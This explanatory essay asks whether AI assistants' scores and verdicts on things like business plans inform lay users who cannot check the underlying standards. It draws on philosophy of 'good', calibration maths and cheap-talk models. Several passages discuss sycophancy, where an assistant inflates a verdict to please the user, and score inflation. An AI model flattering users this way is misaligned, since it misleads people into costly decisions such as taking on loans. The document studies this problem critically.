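# Whether AI assistants' evaluations inform users who cannot check the standards behind them

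## Evaluative replies and users who cannot check them

AI assistants are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. Two of the best known are ChatGPT, from the company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. People use them to draft emails, look up facts and write software. They also use them to get an opinion: whether a plan is sound, whether a short story is any good, which of three flats to rent. An evaluative reply is an assistant's answer to that sort of request, one that rates a thing as good or bad, or as better or worse than something else. It takes several forms, and a single answer often mixes them:

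- a verdict: "Your argument holds up."
- a score: "7 out of 10."
- a ranking: "The second logo is the strongest, then the first."
- praise or criticism: "The dialogue is lively, but the ending feels rushed."
- a recommendation: "Take the job in Leeds."

A recommendation counts as an evaluative reply because it implies a comparison. Advice to take a job, for example, implies that taking it is better than staying put. "The lease runs for five years" is not evaluative, though it might serve as a reason for an evaluation. Rewriting is harder to classify. A new version of someone's paragraph suggests that the old one was worse, but it gives the writer no judgement to rely on or dispute.

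An evaluation should rest on a standard, meaning the criteria, their weights and the level required. For a loaf of bread, the criteria might be crust, crumb and flavour. The weights determine how far a fine crust makes up for a dull flavour. The level required is how good the loaf must be to count as "good", which differs between a village fête and a shop that charges £5. A score of "7 out of 10" shows none of this. A professional baker can often supply the missing standard from experience and then disagree with the score. Many people who ask an assistant for an evaluation cannot do that, and it is unclear when they learn anything about the loaf from the answer.

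### How an assistant comes to produce a verdict

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that takes a string of text and returns a probability for each word that could come next. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in building one. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's billions of numerical weights so that it predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but has few other uses. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again so that the model produces good answers to requests.

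Post-training requires some signal of what "good" means, which developers can provide in several ways. They can give the model sample requests paired with ideal answers. They can also have a second model grade its answers, then reinforce the ones with high grades. The grading model usually learns from people's judgments about which of two answers they preferred. If a request has a known correct answer, developers can check the output against it.

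The grades can come from an AI instead of people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training Claude on invented requests for relationship advice. Claude wrote two responses to each request, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written account of the behaviour it wants.

Developers have an answer key for arithmetic but not for business plans, so the training signal for replies about business plans has to come from examples and ratings. A rater who does not know what makes a business plan sound is in much the same position as the user. He can tell whether the reply is clear and courteous, and whether it seems thorough, but he has trouble telling whether it is right. Developers can hire raters who do know, which helps to some extent.

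An assistant generates a score by the same process as the words around it. It writes "8" because its training made "8" a likely continuation. Many current assistants generate some intermediate reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning may include criteria. But an assistant can produce a score without using explicit criteria, and the number alone does not show whether it used any.

### Not knowing the criteria, and not being able to apply them

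Suppose a woman who has never run a business wants to open a bakery. She shows an assistant the plan she has written and asks what it thinks, and it replies that the plan is "promising, 8 out of 10".

She is a lay user, someone who does not know the relevant standard or cannot apply it. These are separate problems. Suppose she lacks the criteria and does not know what a lender or an experienced shopkeeper looks for in a plan. She may judge hers by its recipes and neat layout, and never notice that it does not show how many weeks the shop could pay rent and wages if sales were half the forecast.

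Now suppose she has read a guide for new businesses and knows that the sales forecast has to be realistic. She forecasts 180 customers a day for a shop on a side street with a supermarket at the end of it. She knows the criterion but cannot apply it, because she doesn't know what similar shops sell.

This distinction matters for any remedy. A written list of criteria helps a user who has never thought about cash reserves a good deal, but it hardly helps one who cannot tell whether "180 customers a day" is plausible. That user needs a well-founded assessment of the figure, which she would have to take on trust.

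Few people are lay users in every subject. A woman who cannot assess her lease may be an excellent judge of bread, and would notice if the assistant praised a recipe with three times too much salt. She might then reasonably trust its opinion of her lease a little less. She would have less reason to increase her trust after a good answer about salt, which is weak evidence that the assistant will answer well about leases.

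A programmer who asks for help with code is often much better placed to check the reply. If the reply is that a function now handles an empty list, he can run it on one and see within seconds whether it fails. But running the code shows only whether it works on the cases he tried, not whether it is secure or whether a colleague will be able to maintain it in two years. A beginner who asks "is this good code?" can therefore be as much a lay user as the woman with the bakery plan.

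She could test the assistant's evaluation by opening the shop, but that would cost her savings and take a year or more, so the result would come too late to guide her decision. It would also be a poor test of the assistant, because roadworks or a lucky location can determine whether the shop survives, however good or bad the plan is.

### How common these requests are

The large usage studies do not count requests for evaluation separately, and their closest categories are a poor match. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each and had a language model classify the messages, so that no person read them. They classed 49% as Asking, which covers any message in which the user seeks information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. This is far too broad to measure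 requests for evaluation, since it includes questions such as "Who was president after Lincoln?" How-to advice (8.5%) includes changing a flat tyre. The label "edit or critique provided text" (10.6%) sounds closer, but the classifier's instructions define it as improving or modifying the user's text, with examples that include shortening a paragraph and proofreading for grammar.

The classifier also puts some requests for evaluation under other labels. For example, "Recommend a good laptop under $1000" goes under products for purchase. Each message gets exactly one of 24 labels, so when someone pastes in a plan, asks for a tidier layout and adds "is this any good?", the label may well cover only the tidying, though the message contains at least two requests. By comparison, *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) identifies 57 types of request, based on an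 analysis of 1,193 conversations.

Anthropic's study of personal guidance provides closer figures. The company started with a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% of those asked what the user personally should do, as in "Should I…?". Of these requests, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% career, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The study's definition excludes many requests to judge an essay or a design.

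In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by their main output instead. Guidance was the main output in 11% of conversations, and more than four-fifths of it was for personal use. Anthropic also puts recommendations at 22% of personal conversations. This seems to be the same category as a share of a smaller total, so the two figures should not be added.

The share of conversations in which users seek feedback on their own work is available only second-hand. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of an earlier Anthropic report, lists a "validation" pattern, in which users apparently have Claude check their work. This pattern accounts for 4.4% of conversations among newer users and 5.6% among people who signed up at least six months earlier.

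A rough guess is that 5% to 10% of conversations with Claude include a request for evaluation, though the true share could be much lower or higher. The share is harder to estimate for ChatGPT, but precision matters less because the volume is so large. Its users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so if even 1% of those messages asked for an evaluation, there would be more than 25 million such requests a day.

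Use has grown since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users, with practical guidance, writing and information-seeking still the leading uses and Asking still the largest category outside work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 28.8% for practical guidance worldwide, almost unchanged from the 29% that Chatterji and colleagues found. The share was only 14.7% in the study's Australian conversations, which shows how much these figures can depend on whose conversations are studied.

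The counts do not directly show how many of the people asking are lay users, but other findings give some indication. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the leading topics when people treated ChatGPT as an advisor were health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%). Laypeople find it hard to check advice in both fields and may wait a long time for the result. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 73% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were sent outside work, where users may have no colleague to tell them that the advice looks odd.

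Judging by Anthropic's June report, the bakery plan is an ordinary case. The work-related plans people make with Claude most often concern new ventures or content strategies, and conversations about starting a business peak on weekends.

### When the reply would inform her

Four conditions have to hold before "promising, 8 out of 10" tells the woman with the bakery plan what she wants to know.

Suppose an assistant calls a woman's plan for a shop "promising" and gives it an 8. She may not be able to tell what standard the assistant used. "Promising" could mean that the plan is well organised for a beginner's, that a bank would probably lend against it, or that the shop would probably last three years. A plan can meet one of these standards and fail the others. If the 8 is accurate on a scale for beginners' plans but she reads it as a lender's score, she may sign a lease because of the misunderstanding.

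An assistant's verdict on a business plan informs a user who cannot check it only if a worse plan would have drawn a worse reply. If the assistant calls nearly every plan "promising" and gives it a 7 or an 8, her 8 shows little more than that she submitted a business plan. How much she learns from the verdict depends on how often poor plans get the same one. This can be calculated, but not from the one plan and one score she has.

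The verdict should not change to please the user. Fitting a reply to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy, is usually called sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a pattern in a model's output and assumes no motive behind it. Suppose a user's bakery plan gets an 8, but would have got a 6 if she hadn't opened with "I've dreamed of this for ten years". Two of her eight points then reflect that sentence rather than the bakery. This can happen even where good plans reliably score above bad ones, if every hopeful owner gets the same two extra points. It is also hard to spot. As *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people can check a factual answer against outside sources, but they can't easily tell from a single reply whether it affirms them too much.

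A user who asks an assistant to rate her plan for a shop, and who cannot check its standards, needs a reason to rely on the rating. One assistant might give an 8 only to plans that experienced shopkeepers would back, while another gives an 8 to every plan. Both would send her the same words. If hers is the discerning one, the reply is accurate, but she cannot tell that from reading it, so if she believes it she is right by luck. A reason would have to come from somewhere else, such as a record of how the assistant's earlier ratings compared with those of experts or with how the businesses fared, or a check she can carry out herself. Fluent prose and a confident tone are not enough, because the replies of the assistant that gives every plan an 8 have them too.

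## What "good" tells a listener who does not know the standard

Suppose the assistant gives no number and tells the woman with the bakery plan only that her plan is good. Several philosophers in the 1950s studied how the word "good" works, mostly to understand moral judgements. Much of what they wrote concerns cars, apples and drivers, and it applies fairly easily to business plans.

### A good car and a red car

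Peter Geach, a British philosopher, pointed out in 1956 that "good car" does not work like "red car". One man may see only that a distant object is red, while his keen-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. Two people cannot combine "it is good" and "it is a car" in the same way, because the first cannot find out whether the object is good without knowing what sort of thing it is.

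Geach called adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal. Similarly, a good first business plan may be a poor business plan.

Geach held that when "good" seems to stand alone, the listener has to supply a noun from the context. If the woman asks "Is this any good?", "this" could be a document, a loan application or a bakery, and the right answer may differ for each.

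A listener can often work out the standard from the noun. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for does not know what "good hygrometer" means, but he knows how to find out. Geach compared him to someone who hears the phrase "the square of the number of people in Sark" without knowing the island's population. Once he learns that a hygrometer measures humidity, he can work out most of what a good one has to do. "Business plan" is less helpful, since the plan may be meant for a bank or for the owner herself.

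### Apples and drivers

J. O. Urmson's *On Grading* (1950) compares calling something good to grading fruit. Its main example, as retold in Beebe's *The Semantics of Good and Right as Gradable Adjectives* (2020), is the British scheme for apples, with the grades Super, Extra Fancy and Domestic. Each grade had criteria, such as size, ripeness and colour. People learn to apply these criteria quite easily, but it is hard to put them into a definition that is both simple and exact. Apples with different combinations of strengths can earn "Extra Fancy", so the grade is not shorthand for one fixed list of features. A grader also doesn't have to like what he grades. A professional taster may give a Bordeaux a high mark but prefer to drink beer.

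A shopper who knows the label but not the grading scheme can misjudge the fruit. In Britain, "Extra Fancy" was the second grade, below Super. The Washington Apple Commission's *Our standards* lists six American grades, with "Washington Extra Fancy" at the top, "US Extra Fancy" just below it and "US No. 1" fifth. A table in the New Zealand Gazette's *Fruit Grading Standards* listed three grades, Extra fancy, Fancy and Good, so an apple labelled "Good" was in the lowest. A Newtown Pippin needed "high characteristic colour" for the top grade but only "characteristic colour" for Good.

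R. M. Hare held that calling something good is mainly a way of recommending it. Brand Blanshard, a critic of Hare, explains in *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism* that on this view the recommending stays the same whether the subject is a fire extinguisher or a man, while the criteria change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, "good" can also describe a thing when people have agreed standards for things of that kind. If one baker tells another that a flour is good for baguettes, the second has a fair idea of how it will behave in the dough, but someone who has never baked learns only that the first baker recommends it.

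Even a familiar phrase can leave the standard open. *The Language of Morals* (Hare, 1952) distinguishes three things people mean by "a good driver": one who handles the car expertly, one who is also considerate to other people on the road, or one who follows the Highway Code, the official British rules. A woman looking for someone to drive her elderly father to hospital would want to know which one the speaker means.

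Geach and Hare disagreed about whether "good" primarily describes or commends. Geach thought it primarily describes, since someone can call a man a good burglar without recommending him. He also remarked that a person with no interest in cricket can know what a good batting wicket is, as long as he understands the game. On both accounts, a listener needs that sort of understanding to infer a thing's features from the word "good", so the dispute matters less for the woman with the plan than it might seem.

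### Good compared with what

Linguists classify "good", like "tall" and "expensive", as a gradable adjective, one that places a thing on a scale. A boy can be tall for a ten-year-old but short for a basketball player. Ten-year-olds and basketball players are comparison classes, the groups the speaker compares him to, and each has its own benchmark, the height at which "tall" begins to apply.

"Tall" comes with a scale, height, but with "good", as Beebe explains, the context has to supply the scale as well as the benchmark. If g(x) is the degree to which a thing x meets the criteria, and b is the benchmark for the comparison class, then "x is good" is true when g(x) ≥ b. The woman hears that her plan meets the benchmark, but she doesn't know what goes into g or how high b is.

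Among friends this rarely causes trouble. In Beebe's example, someone shopping for a lawnmower takes along a neighbour, who stops at one machine and says "That's a good one." Both know that the mower should be electric, roughly what it should cost and which machines the shop has in stock. The woman with the bakery plan shares less of this background with her assistant. It has her plan and whatever else she has told it, and she may not have mentioned that she means to borrow £60,000.

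The case against relying on the bare word can now be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. What "good" conveys about a thing's features depends on the standard that the speaker applies.
2. The listener does not know the standard, and neither the wording nor the situation supplies it.
3. Someone who hears only that a thing meets an unknown standard can work out few of its features.
4. So she learns little about the thing.

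All the accounts above support the first premise. The second is true of a lay user who does not know the criteria, but it may be false of one who knows them and cannot apply them. If the woman who wonders about her 180 customers a day can tell that the assistant's "sound" covers the forecast, and the assistant is right, she learns what she could not find out alone. The argument therefore does not apply to evaluations given to people like her, who probably gain the most from them.

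The third premise needs the word "few" because rival standards overlap. Nearly everyone's idea of a good loaf rules out raw dough in the middle, so a listener who knows nothing about baking still learns from "good loaf" that the middle isn't raw. In general, she learns whatever the plausible standards have in common. She learns a fair amount about a loaf this way, but perhaps little more about a short story than that its sentences make sense.

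### Three phrases that say more than "good"

Assistants seldom stop at "good", and a fuller phrase may supply part of what is missing.

A score of "8 out of 10" shows where the top of the scale is, but not what a typical plan would get. School grades have the same gap. Beebe observes that an A is better than a B but that, strictly speaking, nobody has defined how much better, and an F seems to cover the bottom 50 or 60% of the range. Pupils can still interpret their grades because they see their classmates' marks and learn over the years what a B means at their school. The woman has only one mark, from a scale she has never seen used on anything else.

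"Publishable" is more informative in one respect, because even a writer who doesn't know what editors look for understands what it means to have a story published and could in principle check whether it happens. But the word doesn't specify who would publish the story, and one that a parish newsletter would accept may have no chance at a national magazine. It also doesn't explain why the story would succeed, which would help her write another.

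"Strong for a first draft" includes the comparison class. An editor who has read hundreds of first drafts could judge the story's quality fairly well from those words, but a beginner who has read only her own doesn't know how bad first drafts usually are. She may also remember only "strong" and think the story is strong compared with stories in general, when the phrase could describe one that no magazine would print.

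### What she may learn anyway

Most people couldn't say what makes a hygrometer good, but they can sensibly buy one that a friend who works in a museum calls good. They learn little about the instrument's features this way, but they do learn that somebody competent would choose it, which may be enough for a buyer.

This serious objection limits the argument's conclusion. A listener can have good grounds for a choice while knowing very little about the thing she chooses, but those grounds are her reasons to think that the friend knows about hygrometers and wants the same things from one. Hare makes a related point about advice. Pupils trust a chemistry textbook partly because their own experiments, when they go well, give the results it describes, and a child decides to keep following his elders' advice after finding that it has usually turned out well. The woman has no such history with her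 assistant's advice about bakeries, and the word "good" does not make up for that lack.

The argument also seems not to apply to rankings. The linguist Edward Sapir remarked in *Grading, A Study in Semantics* (1944) that people judge one thing larger than another long before they can measure either. Likewise, someone can rank two plans without deciding how good a plan must be to count as good. If the assistant says that a shop on the high street is a better idea than one by the station, the comparison class is clear and the listener needs no benchmark.

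The criteria and their weights still matter. Suppose the high-street plan deserves 9 for growth and 4 for safety, and the station plan 5 for growth and 7 for safety. With a weight of 0.7 on growth and 0.3 on safety, the high-street plan wins by 7.5 to 5.6. With the weights swapped, the station plan wins by 6.4 to 5.5. A woman who has put her savings into the shop might want the second set of weights, but the ranking alone doesn't show which set produced it. If one plan were better on both criteria, and she cared about nothing else, she could rely on the ranking whatever the weights, but she still wouldn't know whether either shop was worth opening.

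A listener may want to know only what to do, not to learn about the plan. "Take the job in Leeds" is clear even to someone who knows nothing about the job. Hare's account suits this case well, since he ties "good" to guiding choices. But an instruction can be clear without being right for the person who gets it. Geach thought that the only relevant answer to "Why should I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. If the advice to move rests on the salary, and the listener cares mostly about living near her mother, she would understand the advice but be wrong to take it. She can reduce this risk by stating her aims when she asks, which takes no expertise. Stating her aims helps much less with criteria she has never heard of.

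A lay user can get a usable recommendation or ranking without learning much about the thing being evaluated. In either case, she relies on the assistant's standard matching her purposes and on the assistant applying it competently.

### When experts do not share a standard

In the case so far, a standard exists and the woman does not know it. Sometimes, though, the experts have no single standard to tell her about. Urmson recognized this problem, and Blanshard explains it with a dispute over whether Jones is a good man. The two people disputing usually share the criteria and disagree only about the facts, such as whether Jones pays his debts. But a communist and a democrat may disagree about the criteria themselves, and then no third party can settle the dispute. Urmson hoped they would at least agree on health, wealth and happiness as marks of an enlightened moral code.

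Business ideas are hard to judge even for people using the same written criteria. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry. The experts, who had at least five years' experience in their field, scored up to six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size, using a rubric that described every level. If an idea was too vague, they answered only the first question.

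The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For language-technology ideas, alpha was 0.48 on market size, 0.33 on innovativeness and close to zero or below on the other four qualities. For materials chemistry, where only four experts took part, it was 0.08 on market size and −0.28 on technical validity. The screening may explain some of the low agreement, because dropping the vaguest ideas removes easy cases on which everyone would have agreed, and that tends to lower alpha.

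Hirota and colleagues also compared which ideas each expert placed above his or her own median. They found more agreement this way and concluded that the experts share some sense of which ideas are stronger. That is plausible, but the two measures can't be compared directly, because two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third on the overlap measure and about zero on alpha.

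They then asked language models to predict individual experts' scores. One version, the zero-shot judge, received only the rubric. The "aggregate" judge also received up to nine examples scored by other experts, and the "personalized" judge received examples scored by the expert whose score it had to predict. The examples were included in the prompt, without retraining the models, and always concerned different patents from the idea being scored.

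When the model had only the rubric, its agreement with the experts stayed near zero on many of the qualities. Adding other experts' examples usually improved agreement, and adding the expert's own examples usually improved it more. The table shows the share of ideas in an expert's top half that the model, given nine examples, also put in its top half. Picking at random would give about 0.5.

| Quality | Aggregate judge | Personalized judge |
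|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.594 | 0.638 |
| Technical validity | 0.455 | 0.621 |
| Innovativeness | 0.681 | 0.560 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.660 | 0.638 |
| Need validity | 0.611 | 0.619 |
| Market size | 0.486 | 0.667 |

On technical validity and market size, the model did no better than chance when given other experts' examples, but well above chance when given the expert's own. This is some evidence that the experts differ in more than strictness, because a model that had learned only that one expert marks low would have lowered all its scores together, leaving the same ideas in its top half. The model seems to have learned something about what that expert values. But the evidence is mixed, because the aggregate judge did better on innovativeness and slightly better on competitive advantage. Agreement on exact scores was also low. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the personalized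 judge's best alpha was 0.40, on need validity, and its alpha on technical validity was about zero.

One idea in the study was to use a patented method to customise screens in hospital record systems for staff in different roles. The expert and the personalized judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, and the personalized judge described it as a known use that nobody had fully explored. The aggregate judge gave it a 4 and described it as plausible but not obvious. These descriptions are fairly similar, and the scores differ mostly because the judges have different standards for how new an idea must be to earn a 4. Hirota and colleagues note that the more generous standard may not be one that any individual expert holds.

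The same thing could happen to the bakery plan. Suppose a cautious lender would give it a 5, because the loan is unsecured, and an experienced shopkeeper would give it a 9, because the street has no other bakery. An assistant that blended their views might answer "7 out of 10", a score neither of them would give. If she needs the loan, she most needs to know the lender's score.

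## When a verdict carries information

The woman with the bakery plan can get some idea of the standard by asking the assistant to score the plan as a cautious lender would. But if it answers "8 out of 10", she can't tell how informative that score is without knowing what a worse plan would have got.

### High scores and bunched scores

To find out, someone would have to show the assistant several plans and compare its scores with a reference, such as an expert's ratings or what later happened to the shops. The table compares three imaginary assistants' scores for four imaginary plans with a lender's scores.

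| Plan | Lender | Assistant that adds two | Assistant that uses only 7 and 8 | Assistant that always answers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florist | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Café | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Bakery | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Bookshop | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Inflation is how much an assistant's scores exceed the reference judgement on average. It is 2 points for the assistant that adds two, 2.5 for the one that gives only 7s and 8s, and zero for the one that always answers 5. Discrimination is how much the scores differ between better and worse plans. The assistant that always answers 5 has none, so a user who chose it for its lack of inflation would learn nothing from its scores about which plans are better.

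Constant inflation is easy to correct. Anyone who knows that an assistant adds two points to every score can subtract two to get the lender's score, without knowing anything about business. It is harder to find out that the assistant adds two, which takes a record of scores on other plans.

The assistant that uses only 7 and 8 has a worse fault, compression, which means it gives good and bad plans nearly the same score. Someone with its record could read a 7 as a 3 and an 8 as a 7, since the lender's scores average 3 for the plans the assistant gave a 7 and 7 for the plans it gave an 8. This removes the inflation, but no adjustment to the scores can distinguish the florist's plan from the café's.

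Scoring plans within a narrow range can lose information because most assistants choose their words partly at random. The bakery plan might get 7.4 in the morning and 7.7 in the afternoon. Without this randomness, if an assistant gave the four plans 7.2, 7.4, 7.6 and 7.8, a user who knew it used a narrow range could spread the scores out again and lose nothing. With it, spreading out the scores also magnifies the random differences.

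Inflation also compresses scores near the top of the scale. If an assistant adds two points to every score on a ten-point scale, plans that deserve 8, 9 or 10 all get a 10. A user who knows this can subtract two from any lower score, but she can't distinguish between the plans that got a 10.

Calibration is the match between a verdict's wording and how often, or how far, the verdict proves right. It is clearest for probabilities. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. An assistant that calls something "promising" gives no probability. The word can mislead a user only once she has converted it into a probability, and to do that she has to guess how often the assistant uses it.

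### What "promising" does to the odds

Suppose 30% of plans like hers are sound, and the assistant calls 95% of the sound plans and 80% of the unsound ones "promising". Real rates will differ between assistants and tasks.

Of 1,000 such plans, 300 are sound and 700 are not. The assistant calls 845 of them "promising", 285 sound and 560 unsound, so that verdict raises her chance of having a sound plan from 30% to about 34%. It calls the other 155 "not promising", and only 15 of those are sound, so that verdict lowers her chance to about 10%.

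Bayes' rule gives the same answers in one step:

odds after the verdict = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict if the plan is sound, divided by its probability if the plan is unsound. For "promising" it is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. For "not promising" it is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. Before she asked, the odds that the plan was sound were 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 0.51 after "promising", a 34% chance that the plan is sound, and 0.11 after "not promising", a 10% chance. A verdict with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it is warmly worded.

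She doesn't know these rates, though. She might assume that the assistant resembles a sensible friend who praises 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 4, and she would put the chance that her plan is sound at 63%. She would then borrow £60,000 for a plan whose real chance of being sound is about one in three.

The same assumption would not mislead her about criticism. Her imagined friend says "not promising" of 20% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones, which is again a ratio of 0.25, so she would correctly put her chance at 10%. The match is exact only because of the numbers I chose for the example.

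 Still, a user who overrates the assistant's judgement will usually go most wrong over the praise, because that is where its low standards show.

When an assistant praises nearly everything, its rare criticism can tell her more than its praise, because the chances after the verdict must average, across all users, to the 30% they started from. Here 84.5% of users hear "promising" and their chance rises by about 4 points, so the chance for the remaining 15.5% must fall by about 20 points.

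However, criticism can be rare and still uninformative. If the assistant said "not promising" of 5% of sound plans and 5% of unsound ones, its criticism would be even rarer, but users couldn't learn from it whether a plan was sound. Criticism may also be worded as praise. If the assistant usually replies "excellent", then "a solid start" may be its harshest verdict, but only someone who has seen many of its replies would know that.

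*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines how people respond to AI recommendations when they don't know the data-generating process (DGP) behind them. Participants estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, received an AI recommendation and then estimated again, which produced 60,252 pairs of estimates. Those who were already nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, and changed them more when it disagreed. This resembles the lesson about criticism, but here the pattern depends on how sure the participants already were, not on how freely the AI gave each answer.

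### Calibrated and uninformative

A judge who tells every owner that her plan has a 30% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated if 30% of those plans are sound. His answer is useful to an owner who had assumed that nearly all such plans are sound. But she learns nothing specific to her own plan, since he could have given the same answer without reading it.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, helps to separate these two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a sound plan and 0 for an unsound one, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

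Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability and resolution are calculated over groups of plans to which the judge gave the same probability. In each group, f is that probability and s is the share of plans that are sound. The share of sound plans overall is r. Reliability is the average of (f − s)², weighted by group size. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so zero is best. Resolution is the average of (s − r)², weighted the same way, so it grows as the groups differ more in quality. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for these plans, whoever judges them.

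| Who states the probability | After "promising" | After "not promising" | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge who always says 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| A user who knows the assistant's rates | 34% | 10% | 0 | 0.008 | 0.202 |
| A user who assumes rates of 80% and 20% | 63% | 10% | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.276 |

Even a user who interprets the assistant perfectly does less than 4% better than the judge who never opens the plan. About 85% of that gain comes from the rare "not promising" verdict. The user who trusts the assistant too much does worse than if she had ignored it, although its verdicts contain some information.

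Both users have the same resolution because they hear the same verdicts. Knowing the assistant's record better would correct the second user's reliability, but reinterpreting the verdicts could not raise her resolution. Her resolution would rise only if the assistant got better at telling sound plans from unsound ones.

### An adviser who wants a higher estimate

So far the assistant has used its words at fixed rates, but economists have also studied advisers who choose their words for the effect on the listener. They call this "cheap talk" when the adviser gives up nothing by saying the words and the listener can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will report only a range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected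 errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

In the standard example, a plan's quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The adviser knows the quality and the listener doesn't. The listener estimates it, and her loss is the square of her error. The adviser wants her estimate to be too high by a fixed amount b, and his loss is the square of the estimate's distance from that target. Both know b.

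She can't rely on exact numbers from him. With b = 0.05, if she believed whatever he said, he would describe a plan of quality 0.60 as 0.65. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.05, and he would then do better by saying 0.70. However much she subtracts, he gains by adding a little more.

An adviser can credibly report a few broad grades, since exaggerating by a whole grade may raise the user's estimate further than he wants. When she hears a grade, her best estimate is the middle of its range. At the boundary between two grades, the adviser must be indifferent between them, so his target has to lie halfway between the two estimates. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the amount by which his target exceeds the true value.

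With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47:

| Grade | Range of quality | Her estimate | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 13% |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 33% |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 53% |

A fourth range won't fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the others would add up to 1.2. The highest grade is the vaguest, covering everything from slightly below-average plans to superb ones. The lowest grade is fairly precise, so an adviser who wants to push estimates up is most believable when he gives a bad report.

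The larger the adviser's bias, the fewer grades he can use to inform the listener. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that, in this kind of model, four grades require a bias below 1/24, three require a bias below 1/12, and two require a bias below 1/4. At 1/4 or above, nothing he says can inform her. These are the maximum numbers of grades, since it is also stable for him to talk nonsense and for her to ignore him.

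By the same arithmetic, three grades still remove about 81% of her expected squared error. She knows his bias and allows for it, so his grades don't mislead her on average. The conflict of interest does mean she gets less detail, and most of the lost detail is about good plans.

### Where the model fits an assistant badly

It isn't known whether assistants choose their verdicts strategically in this way. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as advisers in this game. They told each model the true value, its own bias and the payoffs, and asked it to send a message.

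The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias, rather than giving broad grades. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gave the models no advantage. Asking them to maximise their own payoff instead of to be honest made almost no difference.

Some of the models could do what the theory describes when told how many ranges to use. The four reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, often stated one of the correct ranges, while the other four almost never did. But the simulated listener had learned from past messages to correct for exaggeration, and against such a listener, revealing everything also served the models better than being vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness is the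 better strategy.

The experiment also left out the hardest part of judging a bakery plan, because it gave the models the true quality as a number. An assistant that reads a plan has to work out the quality itself and may fail. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) studies cheap talk with an adviser who may not know the truth. It finds that the listener can sometimes benefit from doubt about whether the adviser knows it. This result assumes that she has that doubt and reasons correctly from it.

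Many users may take an assistant's verdict literally. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds credulous listeners to the model, alongside sophisticated ones who know how much the adviser exaggerates. If the scale has no upper limit, the adviser can now inflate every report and still give a different one for each true value. Sophisticated listeners subtract the inflation and learn the truth, while credulous ones believe the inflated figure.

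Suppose an adviser wants the average listener's estimate to be half a point too high, and half of his listeners are credulous. He adds 1 point. The credulous half overestimate by 1 and the sophisticated half are right, so the average is half a point too high. If only one listener in ten is credulous, he has to add 5 points to get the same average. In this model, scores become more inflated as fewer people believe them, and the few who still do are badly misled.

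The woman with the plan probably falls between the two types. She may well suspect that assistants' scores run high, but not know whether to take off half a point or three.

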